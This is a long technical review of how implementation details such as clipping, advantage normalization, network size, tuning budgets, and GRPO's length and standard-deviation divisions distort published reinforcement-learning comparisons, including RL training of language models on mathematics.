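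The second problem has 100 actions. Half earn 0, one earns 1 and the rest earn about 0.5. Clipped PPO settled on one of the 0.5 actions in about half of the runs. At the start of training, 72% of minibatches of 32 don't include the best action, and updates on those minibatches raise the probability of the 0.5 actions. With a learning rate 100 times lower, clipped PPO still got stuck in 15% of runs, while PPO with a reverse KL penalty found the best action in all 20 runs. With 1,000 actions, the penalty version succeeded in about 30% of runs and the clipped version in under 10%.

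In the third case, the policy climbs a lower peak at +1 because it is closer to the starting distribution than the higher peak at −2. A Beta distribution avoids this failure and the first because it has fixed endpoints and can start out nearly uniform.

These are toy problems, and Hsu and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.1 so that the failures would appear quickly. They say similar failures occur at other rates. The problems don't show up on the benchmarks because the MuJoCo tasks have bounded actions and mostly smooth rewards with a single peak, and Atari games offer at most 18 actions. With Beta policies, a KL penalty did as well as or better than clipping on most of the MuJoCo tasks, though not on Humanoid. Beta policies with the usual clip also doubled PPO's reward on Humanoid over a million steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues used Gaussian distributions in every run, so their sweep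 of more than 50 choices could not have found the benefit of Beta policies.

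## Published gains that shrank when the older method got the same details

PPO's lead over TRPO shrank when Engstrom and colleagues gave both methods the same details. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups re-ran other published comparisons, giving the older method the details or tuning that the newer one had received. Some gains vanished, some turned out to have a different cause, and a few held up.

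### A variance reduction that came from the code

Policy gradient estimates are noisy. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, a quantity that depends only on the state, from the advantage estimate, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. In 2017 and 2018, several papers proposed baselines $\phi(s,a)$ that also depend on the action and could in principle remove more noise. Subtracting such a baseline does change the average gradient, so these methods add a term to correct for it:

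$$\hat{g} = \left(\hat{A} - \phi(s,a)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \mid s}\left[\phi(s,a)\right].$$

One of these methods, Q-Prop, learned faster than TRPO. The Q-Prop paper presented the method as unbiased, and researchers usually attributed such gains to the new baselines reducing variance.

In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting the gradient's variance into the parts caused by the states the agent visits, the action it samples in a state, and everything that happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can remove only the variance from sampling the action. On Humanoid, with plain discounted returns, later events contributed so much more variance that even a perfect baseline would have helped little. With generalized advantage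 estimation, a perfect baseline would have helped, but the learned baselines gave similar variance whether or not they depended on the action.

The group found the real cause of Q-Prop's lead in its code. Like most policy gradient programs, it normalizes the advantage signal, but it leaves the correction term as it is:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}}\left(\hat{A} - \phi(s,a) - \hat{\mu}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \mid s}\left[\phi(s,a)\right].$$

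Suppose the advantage part should contribute 2 to the gradient for one weight and the correction 1, and $\hat{\sigma}$ is 5. The code divides only the advantage part by $\hat{\sigma}$, so it adds 0.4 and 1, and the correction makes up 71% of the total instead of a third. The policy update then depends on the learned function $\phi$ much more than it should, which makes the gradient less noisy but biased.

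Dividing the correction by $\hat{\sigma}$ as well removes the bias. Tucker and colleagues ran both versions and TRPO with ten seeds each. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the original code beat TRPO, while the corrected version did about as well as TRPO. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, the three hardly differed. Q-Prop's gain was therefore real, but it came from accepting bias to reduce variance, which its paper did not describe.

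Liu and colleagues reported that their action-dependent baseline reduced variance by up to six orders of magnitude. In their code, however, the value network fit poorly, and a baseline that ignored the action reduced variance by about as much. The code also fit the baseline to each batch before using it on that batch, so a large enough network could memorize the advantages and leave the policy nothing to learn from. When Tucker and colleagues moved the fitting to after the policy update, the versions with and without action dependence performed equally well. The original order still scored highest on Humanoid but was unstable on HalfCheetah.

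A bug in the code for the third method, LAX, gave it a different advantage estimator from its comparison method. The code also logged the variance of an estimator that neither method used. With both faults fixed, LAX no longer outperformed the comparison method on a pendulum-balancing task. That task is very easy, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. It also doesn't apply to the other experiments in the LAX paper, which used separate code.

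### Details that belong to one algorithm

Giving methods the same implementation details assumes that those details can be transferred between them. Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using four methods that learn from stored experience. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) maximizes reward plus a bonus for random behaviour. MPO, AWR and AWAC give each action a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated value, then train the policy to imitate the weighted actions. The researchers derived all four methods from one objective so that they could sort the remaining differences into algorithm and implementation.

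With each method's own implementation details, SAC was best on four of six MuJoCo tasks, MPO on Ant and AWR on Swimmer. Furuta and colleagues then swapped details between the methods. SAC's details included clipped double Q-learning, which trains two networks to predict an action's value and uses the lower prediction, and a tanh function that keeps actions within bounds. MPO's code included layer normalization, which rescales the outputs of a network layer.

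| Detail | Method | Ant, without → with | Humanoid, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped double Q-learning | SAC | 1,163 → 5,532 | 768 → 8,081 |
| | MPO | 6,584 → 7,179 | 5,709 → 6,858 |
| | AWAC | 3,008 → 3,659 | 2,738 → 5,243 |
| Tanh on actions | SAC | no finite score → 5,532 | 108 → 8,081 |
| | MPO | 6,584 → 2,880 | 5,709 → 6,688 |
| | AWR | 1,127 → 445 | 5,573 → 2,304 |
| Layer normalization | SAC | 5,532 → 7,349 | 8,081 → 8,146 |
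| | MPO | 2,135 → 6,584 | 5,039 → 5,709 |
| | AWR | 1,127 → 639 | 5,573 → 5,962 |

Furuta and colleagues call a detail co-adapted when a method depends on it even though it does not follow from the method's central idea. The clearest example is tanh, which squeezes all actions between −1 and 1. SAC fails to learn without it, but it more than halves the scores of AWR on both tasks and of MPO on Ant. Furuta and colleagues suspect that SAC needs tanh because of its bonus for randomness. A Gaussian's randomness grows without limit as it widens, so SAC can keep increasing the bonus by spreading its actions further. Tanh gives the bonus a maximum by limiting the range of actions.

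The group's conclusion that clipped double Q-learning gives MPO and AWAC little or no benefit is less well supported, because the technique nearly doubled AWAC's score on Humanoid and raised MPO's by a fifth. It is more accurate to say that MPO and AWAC benefit from it but, unlike SAC, don't depend on it.

Transferring layer normalization to SAC reversed a published ranking on Ant. MPO had beaten SAC by about 1,050 points, but SAC with layer normalization beat MPO by 765. The same change lowered SAC's score on HalfCheetah from 15,254 to 13,074, so it would not be a good default for every task.

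Comparing methods with identical code is not always fair, because they respond differently to network size. On Ant, MPO scored slightly higher than SAC with the small network from AWR's code (3,587 against 3,290), but SAC scored higher with the large network from MPO's code (7,495 against 6,584). The large network also reduced AWR's score from 1,127 to 35. On HalfCheetah, MPO scored 11,769 with its own network and had no finite score with SAC's. The choice of a single network for all methods therefore helps decide which one wins. Choosing the best network for each method from the same list avoids this.

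Furuta and colleagues mostly changed one detail at a time. For example, they did not test MPO with clipped double Q-learning against SAC with layer normalization, so the table cannot be used to rank the methods, each with its best combination of details.

### Removing the details instead of sharing them

*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) examined implementation details in offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a fixed dataset without letting it try actions. The main difficulty is that the agent overestimates the value of actions missing from the data. Two leading methods of the time, CQL and Fisher-BRC, each added a new idea and several other changes to SAC. CQL used larger networks and a lower policy learning rate, pre-trained the policy by imitation, and picked the best of several sampled actions at test time. Fisher-BRC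 also used larger networks and added a constant to every reward. Both dropped part of SAC's randomness bonus.

When Fujimoto and Gu removed these extra changes and kept the headline ideas, performance fell sharply on many datasets. They then built a rival from TD3, an earlier online method, by adding one term that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \left(\pi(s)-a\right)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q|}.$$

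The formula for $\lambda$ matters because $Q$ is in units of reward and the imitation term is not. If a typical $Q$ is 300, $\lambda$ is about 0.008 and the first term is about 2.5. If every reward were 100 times larger, $\lambda$ would be 100 times smaller and the first term would still be about 2.5. The only other change was to normalize the states.

The table gives scores summed over 15 MuJoCo datasets, with the standard deviation over five seeds. An expert scores about 100 on each dataset.

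| Method | Total score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 595.3 ± 91.5 | not given |
| CQL | 764.3 ± 61.5 | 4 h 11 min |
| Fisher-BRC | 974.6 ± 108.3 | 2 h 12 min |
| TD3 with the imitation term | 979.3 ± 33.4 | 39 min |

The simple method tied with Fisher-BRC overall in less than a third of the time. This undermines the claim that offline learning needed the added complexity, at least on these datasets. Fisher-BRC still scored higher on some of them, such as the HalfCheetah data from a random policy, where it scored 32.2 against the simple method's 10.2.

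The result for CQL is less certain. Fujimoto and Gu ran the CQL authors' code with the settings from the CQL paper, which worked better than the code's defaults, and still got lower scores than the paper reported. The simple method also scored almost nothing on the larger mazes of a navigation benchmark, where Fujimoto and Gu had to turn off state normalization because it hurt performance.

They also warn in their appendix about copying scores from other papers. The benchmark's maintainers had released a newer version of the datasets, and the same program with the same settings scored very differently on it. Its score fell from 99.5 to 59.3 on one Hopper dataset and rose from 25.2 to 81.8 on one Walker2d dataset. Both changes are larger than most gaps between methods.

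### Teams of agents in StarCraft

QMIX (2018) trains a team of agents that share one reward. Each agent learns the value of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these into a value for the whole team. QMIX constrains this network so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. This limits what the network can represent. Later variants such as QPLEX and WQMIX loosened the constraint and reported beating QMIX on a set of StarCraft battles.

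Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, read the variants' code and found that they differed from QMIX in much more than the constraint. QPLEX's mixing network, for example, had 476,000 parameters, while QMIX's had 41,000. They kept all networks within the same range of sizes and searched the same lists of optimizers, learning rates, batch sizes, buffer sizes and exploration schedules for each method. They tuned on two scenarios and tested on the hardest ones. The table gives median win rates in percent. VDN, an older and simpler method, only adds up the agents' values.

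| Scenario | QMIX, original settings | QMIX, retuned | QPLEX, retuned | WQMIX, retuned | VDN, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 84 | 78 | 75 | 87 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 75 | 68 | 56 | 43 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 |

The largest effects came from ordinary settings. With games collected in parallel, switching QMIX's optimizer from RMSProp to Adam took it from losing every game on the corridor map to winning nearly all of them. Exploring for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points on the 6h_vs_8z map.

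Averaged over nine hard scenarios and a predator–prey task, retuned QMIX scored 94.9%, QPLEX 92.5%, VDN 91.2% and WQMIX 90.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms its variants, but the evidence is weak because most of QMIX's lead over VDN came from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, one of the two scenarios used for tuning. Over the other eight StarCraft scenarios, QMIX averages 96.8% and VDN 96.4%. The experiment does show that the variants' reported advantage over QMIX disappeared.

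Researchers believed that PPO needed too much data to train teams of agents. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) suggested that this belief came partly from using settings carried over from single-agent tasks. Single-agent programs commonly split each batch into 32 or 64 minibatches and pass over it tens of times. On StarCraft, Yu and colleagues got the best results on 22 of 23 maps without splitting the batch, and they recommend at most ten passes on hard maps. That makes about ten gradient steps per batch instead of several hundred.

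With these settings, PPO matched or beat QMIX on most maps. To keep the comparison fair, Yu and colleagues reimplemented QMIX and tuned it with a grid search as large as PPO's.

### Two versions of the same comparison method

Both groups tested tuned QMIX programs on the same nine hard StarCraft scenarios, which makes it possible to check one against the other.

| Scenario | PPO (Yu and colleagues) | QMIX (Yu and colleagues) | QMIX (Hu and colleagues) |
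|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 | 9.4 | 84 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 39.1 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 | 75.8 | 90 |
| corridor | 100.0 | 84.4 | 100 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 | 82.8 | 75 |
| Average of all nine | 93.7 | 73.5 | 94.3 |

Neither group calculated the averages in the last row. PPO leads one version of QMIX by 20 points and ties with the other. The two groups measured win rates somewhat differently, which could explain a gap of a few points but hardly the gap on 6h_vs_8z. A likelier cause is the longer exploration schedule that Hu and colleagues gave QMIX on that one scenario, an exception to their otherwise shared settings.

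Yu and colleagues matched the size of the two searches, as critics usually ask. But a search can only find settings on its list, and a list that covers the right range for one method may miss it for another. This problem may also affect their results in a football game, where PPO succeeded in at least 65% of episodes in every scenario and QMIX in at most 16%. That gap is too large to be noise, but it could come from poor tuning of QMIX.

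### Older image classifiers with newer recipes

Such confounded comparisons also occur outside reinforcement learning. For years, researchers compared new image classifiers against ResNet, a family of models from 2015. Meanwhile, training methods improved, with better optimizers and more varied distortions of the training images. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained an unmodified ResNet-50 with these newer methods and no extra data, and it classified 80.4% of the ImageNet test images correctly on its first guess. They published their settings, hoping others would use them for comparison.

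If researchers train a new design with a current recipe and copy ResNet's accuracy from an old paper, they measure the combined effect of the design and the recipe. Wightman and colleagues removed this confound by also training other popular models with their procedure. However, a recipe that suits ResNet-50 may not suit every design, just as SAC's network did not suit MPO.

### Do re-runs under-tune the new method?

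A researcher whose method loses its lead in a re-run can object that the re-run's authors tuned the old method more carefully than the new one. The two QMIX programs show that uneven tuning can happen even when authors intend to be fair.

The most useful check on a re-run is whether the new method still reaches its originally reported scores. The re-run by Hu and colleagues passes for QPLEX and the other methods that learn values, which did better with the shared search than in earlier publications. QMIX therefore caught up with rivals that had themselves improved. The check goes less well for LICA, a variant that drops the constraint altogether and finished behind WQMIX. Hu and colleagues cut LICA's value network from about 29.7 million parameters to 389,000 to equalize network sizes, so its poor score is weak evidence against the idea behind it. The CQL program in the offline experiment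 also fails the check, since it fell short of its published scores.

A different version of the objection applies to Tucker and colleagues. They ran the corrected Q-Prop with the original code's default settings, and a search might have found settings that suited the unbiased version better. Carelessness or bias against the method is unlikely to explain their result, though, because four of Q-Prop's five authors also co-wrote the re-run. The variance measurements also support them, since learned action-dependent baselines left about as much variance as learned baselines that ignored the action. Variance reduction is therefore unlikely to have produced Q-Prop's original lead.

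Unequal search budgets also distort results through luck alone. If all the settings in a search are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 600, about what SAC showed on Hopper, the best of 20 runs will score on average about 1,120 points above the true mean, and the best of five about 700. A method that got 20 tries would therefore appear to beat an identical method that got five by about 420 points. Running the chosen setting again with fresh seeds removes this error, and Fujimoto and Gu tuned their one parameter on a seed that they left out of the final results. Even with fresh seeds, a larger search keeps the advantage of finding settings that really are better.

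Adam can imitate gradient descent with momentum, so a complete search over Adam's learning rate $\alpha$ and its $\epsilon$ could not leave Adam worse than the simpler optimizer. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 1,000 and $\alpha$ is 10, $\sqrt{\hat{v}}$ is negligible next to $\epsilon$ and each step is almost exactly $-0.01\,\hat{m}$, which is a momentum step. If Adam does worse in an experiment, either the search was too narrow or the result is noise. With a small tuning budget, the simpler optimizer may still be the better choice because it has fewer settings to get wrong. A ranking of optimizers therefore means little without the ranges searched and the number of runs allowed.

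### Gains that held up

On three tasks, SAC still outperformed MPO, AWR and AWAC after every change Furuta and colleagues made to them. The table compares standard SAC's score with the best score from any tested variant of those methods.

| Task | SAC, standard | Best rival variant |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,254 | 12,028 (MPO with clipped double Q-learning) |
| Humanoid | 8,081 | 6,858 (MPO with clipped double Q-learning) |
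| Walker2d | 5,820 | 4,906 (AWR with layer normalization and a different activation function) |

The rivals fell short of SAC even though each of their entries is the best of about a dozen or more variants. SAC's lead comes from its full combination of components, however. Without clipped double Q-learning, SAC scored far below MPO on Humanoid.

Hu and colleagues also tested QMIX's constraint directly by removing it from two other methods that do not need it to choose actions. With the rest of the code unchanged, both methods learned more slowly. They argue that the constraint rules out many combinations of weights that could not be right in a game where the agents' interests never conflict. In games where those interests do conflict, the constraint may do harm, and they give a small example in which QMIX settles on the wrong actions.

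The cleanest case is a change that Tucker and colleagues made to TRPO. The usual value network does not know how many steps remain before the time limit. For a robot that earns 3 points a step, the discounted return of about 300 falls to about 29 with ten steps left, though the robot may look exactly the same at both moments. They therefore had the network predict a rate of reward $u$ and an offset $b$, and multiplied the rate by the discounted time left before the last step $T$:

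$$V(s_t) = u(s_t)\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}\right) + b(s_t).$$

This version beat plain TRPO on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, with five seeds per environment. It also beat TRPO with an added baseline, whether or not that baseline depended on the action. All four programs used the same code except for how they estimated values.

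## Reinforcement learning for language models: the same problem at larger scale

Companies and researchers now train language models with the same kind of policy gradient methods that trained the simulated robots. Language models add new implementation details, such as how to weight long answers, how to word the prompt and how many digits to store for each number. The popular method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) includes two such details in its published formula, and both change what the model learns.

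### How rewards train a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes only once, after the last token.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Its predictions are reliable only for text similar to its training data, so the policy's training objective subtracts a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced OpenAI's RLHF summarization work using open Pythia models of several sizes and documented the implementation choices. The reproduction is good evidence that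 these choices work together, but it does not show how much each one contributes.

For mathematics, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way in 2025, starting from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Liu, Chen and colleagues dropped the KL penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), because a checker does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. Two programs for reinforcement learning on language models may therefore differ in whether they include this penalty.

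### GRPO and the factor in front of its sum

PPO needs a value network, which is expensive to train for a language model. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without one. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and the program compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The objective is then, as Cui, Li and Li (2026) write it in *A Brief Overview*,

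$$J(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right],$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for token $t$.

The inner part is PPO's clipped objective. The two additions are division by the answer's length, $|o_i|$, and by the group's standard deviation. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, give a version that also includes a KL penalty and a small constant to prevent division by zero. They state that GRPO differs from PPO only in how it computes the advantage, but their formula also divides by the answer's length.

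### Dividing by the length of the answer

Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long answer a weight of −0.001, so the long answer is penalised a tenth as much per token. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones for the same reason.

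Dividing by answer length is equivalent to changing the reward. On the first gradient step after the model writes its answers, the clip has no effect, and GRPO's update is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of $\hat{A}_i/|o_i|$, with the group's mean and standard deviation treated as constants. If half the answers in a group are correct, the effective rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Task's reward | Effective reward under GRPO |
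|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 0 | −0.01 |

Although the task doesn't reward answers for being short or long, a model earns more by answering briefly when it can solve a problem and loses less by writing a longer wrong answer when it can't.

Other divisors avoid this. If the program divides by the total number of tokens in the minibatch, here 1,100, every token of both wrong answers gets a weight of about −0.0009. But tokens in a minibatch of short answers still count for more than tokens in a minibatch of long ones. Dividing by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, removes that difference too. In code, these versions may differ only in the arguments of one averaging function.

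The same division is common in PPO programs for language models, although PPO's objective contains no such term. Liu and colleagues found it in all five popular open-source programs they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They suspect that it came from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. Pretraining programs pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, answers differ in length, so the same line of code divides by a number that varies from answer to answer.

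A differential test of these five programs would have missed the problem, because they all share it. The problem also confounds earlier findings. Two projects had reported that answers grew longer during PPO training, but this does not independently confirm the growth seen with GRPO, because their code contained the same division.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

With rewards of 1 and 0, the second division depends only on the pass rate $p$, the share of the group's answers that are correct. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

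$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

With one correct answer out of eight, the correct one gets 2.65. If half are correct, each gets 1.

Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because questions that are very easy or very hard for the model get more weight than they would without the division. How much more follows from adding up a group's contributions. On the first gradient step, and leaving aside the length division, a question contributes

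$$w(p)\,\left(\bar{g}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{g}_{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of the correct or wrong answers. The weight $w(p)$ is $p(1-p)$ without the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it.

| Pass rate | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Weight without the division | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
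| 1/4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7/8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Questions that the model solves half the time get the most weight whether or not the update divides by the standard deviation. The division only narrows the gap, so that a question with a pass rate of 1/8 gets 66% of the top weight instead of 44%. Whether this is a bias also depends on what one wants to maximize. Without the division, the update follows the gradient of the average pass rate. With it, and with large groups, the update follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises fastest near 0 and 1. Under that measure, raising a question's pass rate from 0 to 1/8 counts almost three times as much as raising it from 7/16 to 9/16. Someone might reasonably prefer that, but the preference is not obvious from GRPO's formula.

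A less defensible side effect of the division is that it removes the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but the program gives a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting and one answer earns it. That answer's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group. A small bonus can therefore dominate training on hard questions, where most groups contain no correct answer. If every reward in the group is the same, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as Cui and colleagues point out.

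Libraries also compute the standard deviation differently. PyTorch's function divides by $G-1$ by default and NumPy's by $G$. In a group of eight, dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ changes a normalized advantage of 2.65 to 2.47. This factor is the same for every group of that size, so Adam largely cancels it, but it still changes the relative weight of any KL penalty, as advantage normalization does in PPO.

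### Tests of the two divisions

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. Apart from a constant factor, its advantages match those of RLOO, an older method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. For a group of $G$ answers, RLOO's advantages are exactly $G/(G-1)$ times those of Dr. GRPO.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open base model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, but only under GRPO did they keep growing after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the five test sets were also much shorter. The group claims that Dr. GRPO uses tokens more efficiently at similar accuracy. A second comparison, on a version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra mathematics pretraining, showed the same pattern.

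This is good evidence that the divisions lengthen wrong answers on small models, and the derivation above makes the length division the likely cause. But Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, so the experiment doesn't show which one causes the effect. Testing the two versions that keep only one division would separate the effects of the two divisions. The experiment also doesn't rule out a real link between length and reasoning, since answers grew longer even without the divisions.

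The size of the effect varies between studies. *R²PO* (2026) measured the length of answers to 100 grade-school word problems. Under GRPO the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct answer stayed at 212. A 5% change on so few problems is weak evidence, partly because the model may get different problems wrong after training, and those may need longer answers. The table's caption refers to an explosion of length late in training, but the GRPO model had trained for only 100 steps.

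*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the opposite trend, with answers becoming shorter as accuracy rose under both PPO and GRPO. It used three sets of four problems from a difficult mathematics competition, which the base model solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. The result fits the effective rewards above, since a model that finds correct answers increases its effective reward by shortening them. The model could also simply be dropping unproductive steps as it learns the problems.

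The length effect in GRPO shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones. Because these changes act on different answers, they don't cancel, even though the advantages in a group sum to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as "not very significant" in GRPO, arguing that the contributions of correct and wrong answers generally balance. The paper finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens and clips many more tokens. The importance of the length division therefore depends on the kind of clipping.

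The starting model matters as well. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), GRPO trained unstably on Qwen3-1.7B-Base but stably on a 1.5B model that had already been trained on a reasoning model's output. The paper attributes the instability to the base model's answers varying much more in length for the same prompt, which makes their token weights vary more too. That explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not hold answer lengths fixed.

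*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and the trends it found held after it switched to the unbiased version, which removes the division. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the effect outside reinforcement learning too, where a supervised method produced longer answers when it learned from both correct and wrong answers than when it learned from correct ones only. That comparison changed the training data, not the division, so it is better evidence for the role of wrong answers than for the role of the formula.

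### When two programs compute one policy

Large training runs usually use one program to generate answers as fast as possible and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they can give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they round numbers differently.

The two common 16-bit formats are bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, and FP16, which keeps eleven. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. FP16 gives 258 in either order. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order, for example because they group requests differently, can therefore get different sums.

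The disagreement can affect token probabilities. A model's score for a token, before conversion into a probability, might be about 20. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 0.125, so the rounding error is up to 0.0625, which changes the token's odds by up to 6%. FP16 stores multiples of 1/64 in that range, so the odds change by less than 1%. But FP16 has a narrower range, so very small gradients round to zero unless the program scales them up first. Many programs convert scores to 32 bits before computing probabilities, which avoids part of the problem but cannot undo rounding in earlier layers.

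These errors make training off-policy, because the answers come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained. If the generator supplies the old probabilities in $\rho_{i,t}$, the ratios differ from 1 before any update, and the clip can stop some tokens from contributing to the first step. If the trainer recomputes them, every ratio starts at exactly 1, so the check that the ICLR Blog Track post recommends for PPO passes even though the mismatch remains. The example program in *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training language models to act in websites and games, recomputes the probabilities after generation.

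The recomputed version also loses the guarantee that subtracting a baseline, such as the group's mean, leaves the average gradient unchanged. That guarantee holds only if the samples come from the policy whose gradient the program takes. If they come from a different policy, the baseline adds a small bias to the gradient.

Small errors in each token's probability add up over an answer. If each token's log-probability is off by a random 0.03, each token's probability ratio stays well within a clipping limit of 0.2. But over 1,000 tokens, independent errors add up to about $0.03 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.95$, so the probability of the whole answer is typically off by a factor of about 2.6. Reweighting whole answers to correct the mismatch would therefore add a lot of noise. Reweighting token by token adds less noise but corrects only part of the mismatch.

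Different settings can cause a much larger mismatch between the generator and the trainer than rounding does. For example, a sampling temperature below 1 makes the model favor likely tokens more strongly. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a generator running at a temperature of 0.6 draws the second token only 2.5% of the time. A trainer that computes probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be learning from samples drawn from a noticeably different policy than the one it assumes.

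The arithmetic gives the possible size of these errors but doesn't measure their effect on training. An experiment on number formats has to change only the format and run several seeds for each version. The generator's settings should also stay the same, because a faster format may tempt a researcher to generate more answers per prompt, which makes GRPO's groups larger.

### The starting score depends on the prompt

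A gain is the final score minus the starting score, and a base model's starting score depends heavily on its prompt. Researchers usually wrap each question in a template, a fixed text that tells the model how to respond. DeepSeek's R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. The Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format.

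Liu and colleagues tested two untrained Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics test sets. They used the most likely token at each step, up to a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Worked examples" means the prompt began with four solved problems.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
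| Qwen template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model scored zero with one template and 38.2% with no template. The group suspects that Alibaba included question-and-answer texts in the models' pretraining data, which would explain why a question without a template works best.

Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with Dr. GRPO under three of these prompts. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs reached about 40%, a gain of about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with the bare question. Most of the 32-point gain was recovered ability that the R1 template had suppressed. They conclude that researchers should be more careful about crediting large gains to reinforcement learning.

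The effect of the training questions also depended on the template. Narrow question sets led to lower final scores with the R1 template, but a set of simple grade-school problems gave the best result with the Qwen template. Testing question sets under only one template could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong set for another.

The same care applies to their own main result, a score of 43.3% by a 7B model on a 2024 mathematics competition with the Qwen template. The test has 30 problems, so the trained model solved 13. The untrained model solved five with the same template and probably six with the bare question. The table lists 0.2 for that last entry, but the row's average is correct only if the value is 20.0. The gain is large from either starting point, but a lead of one or two problems over a rival model would mean little.

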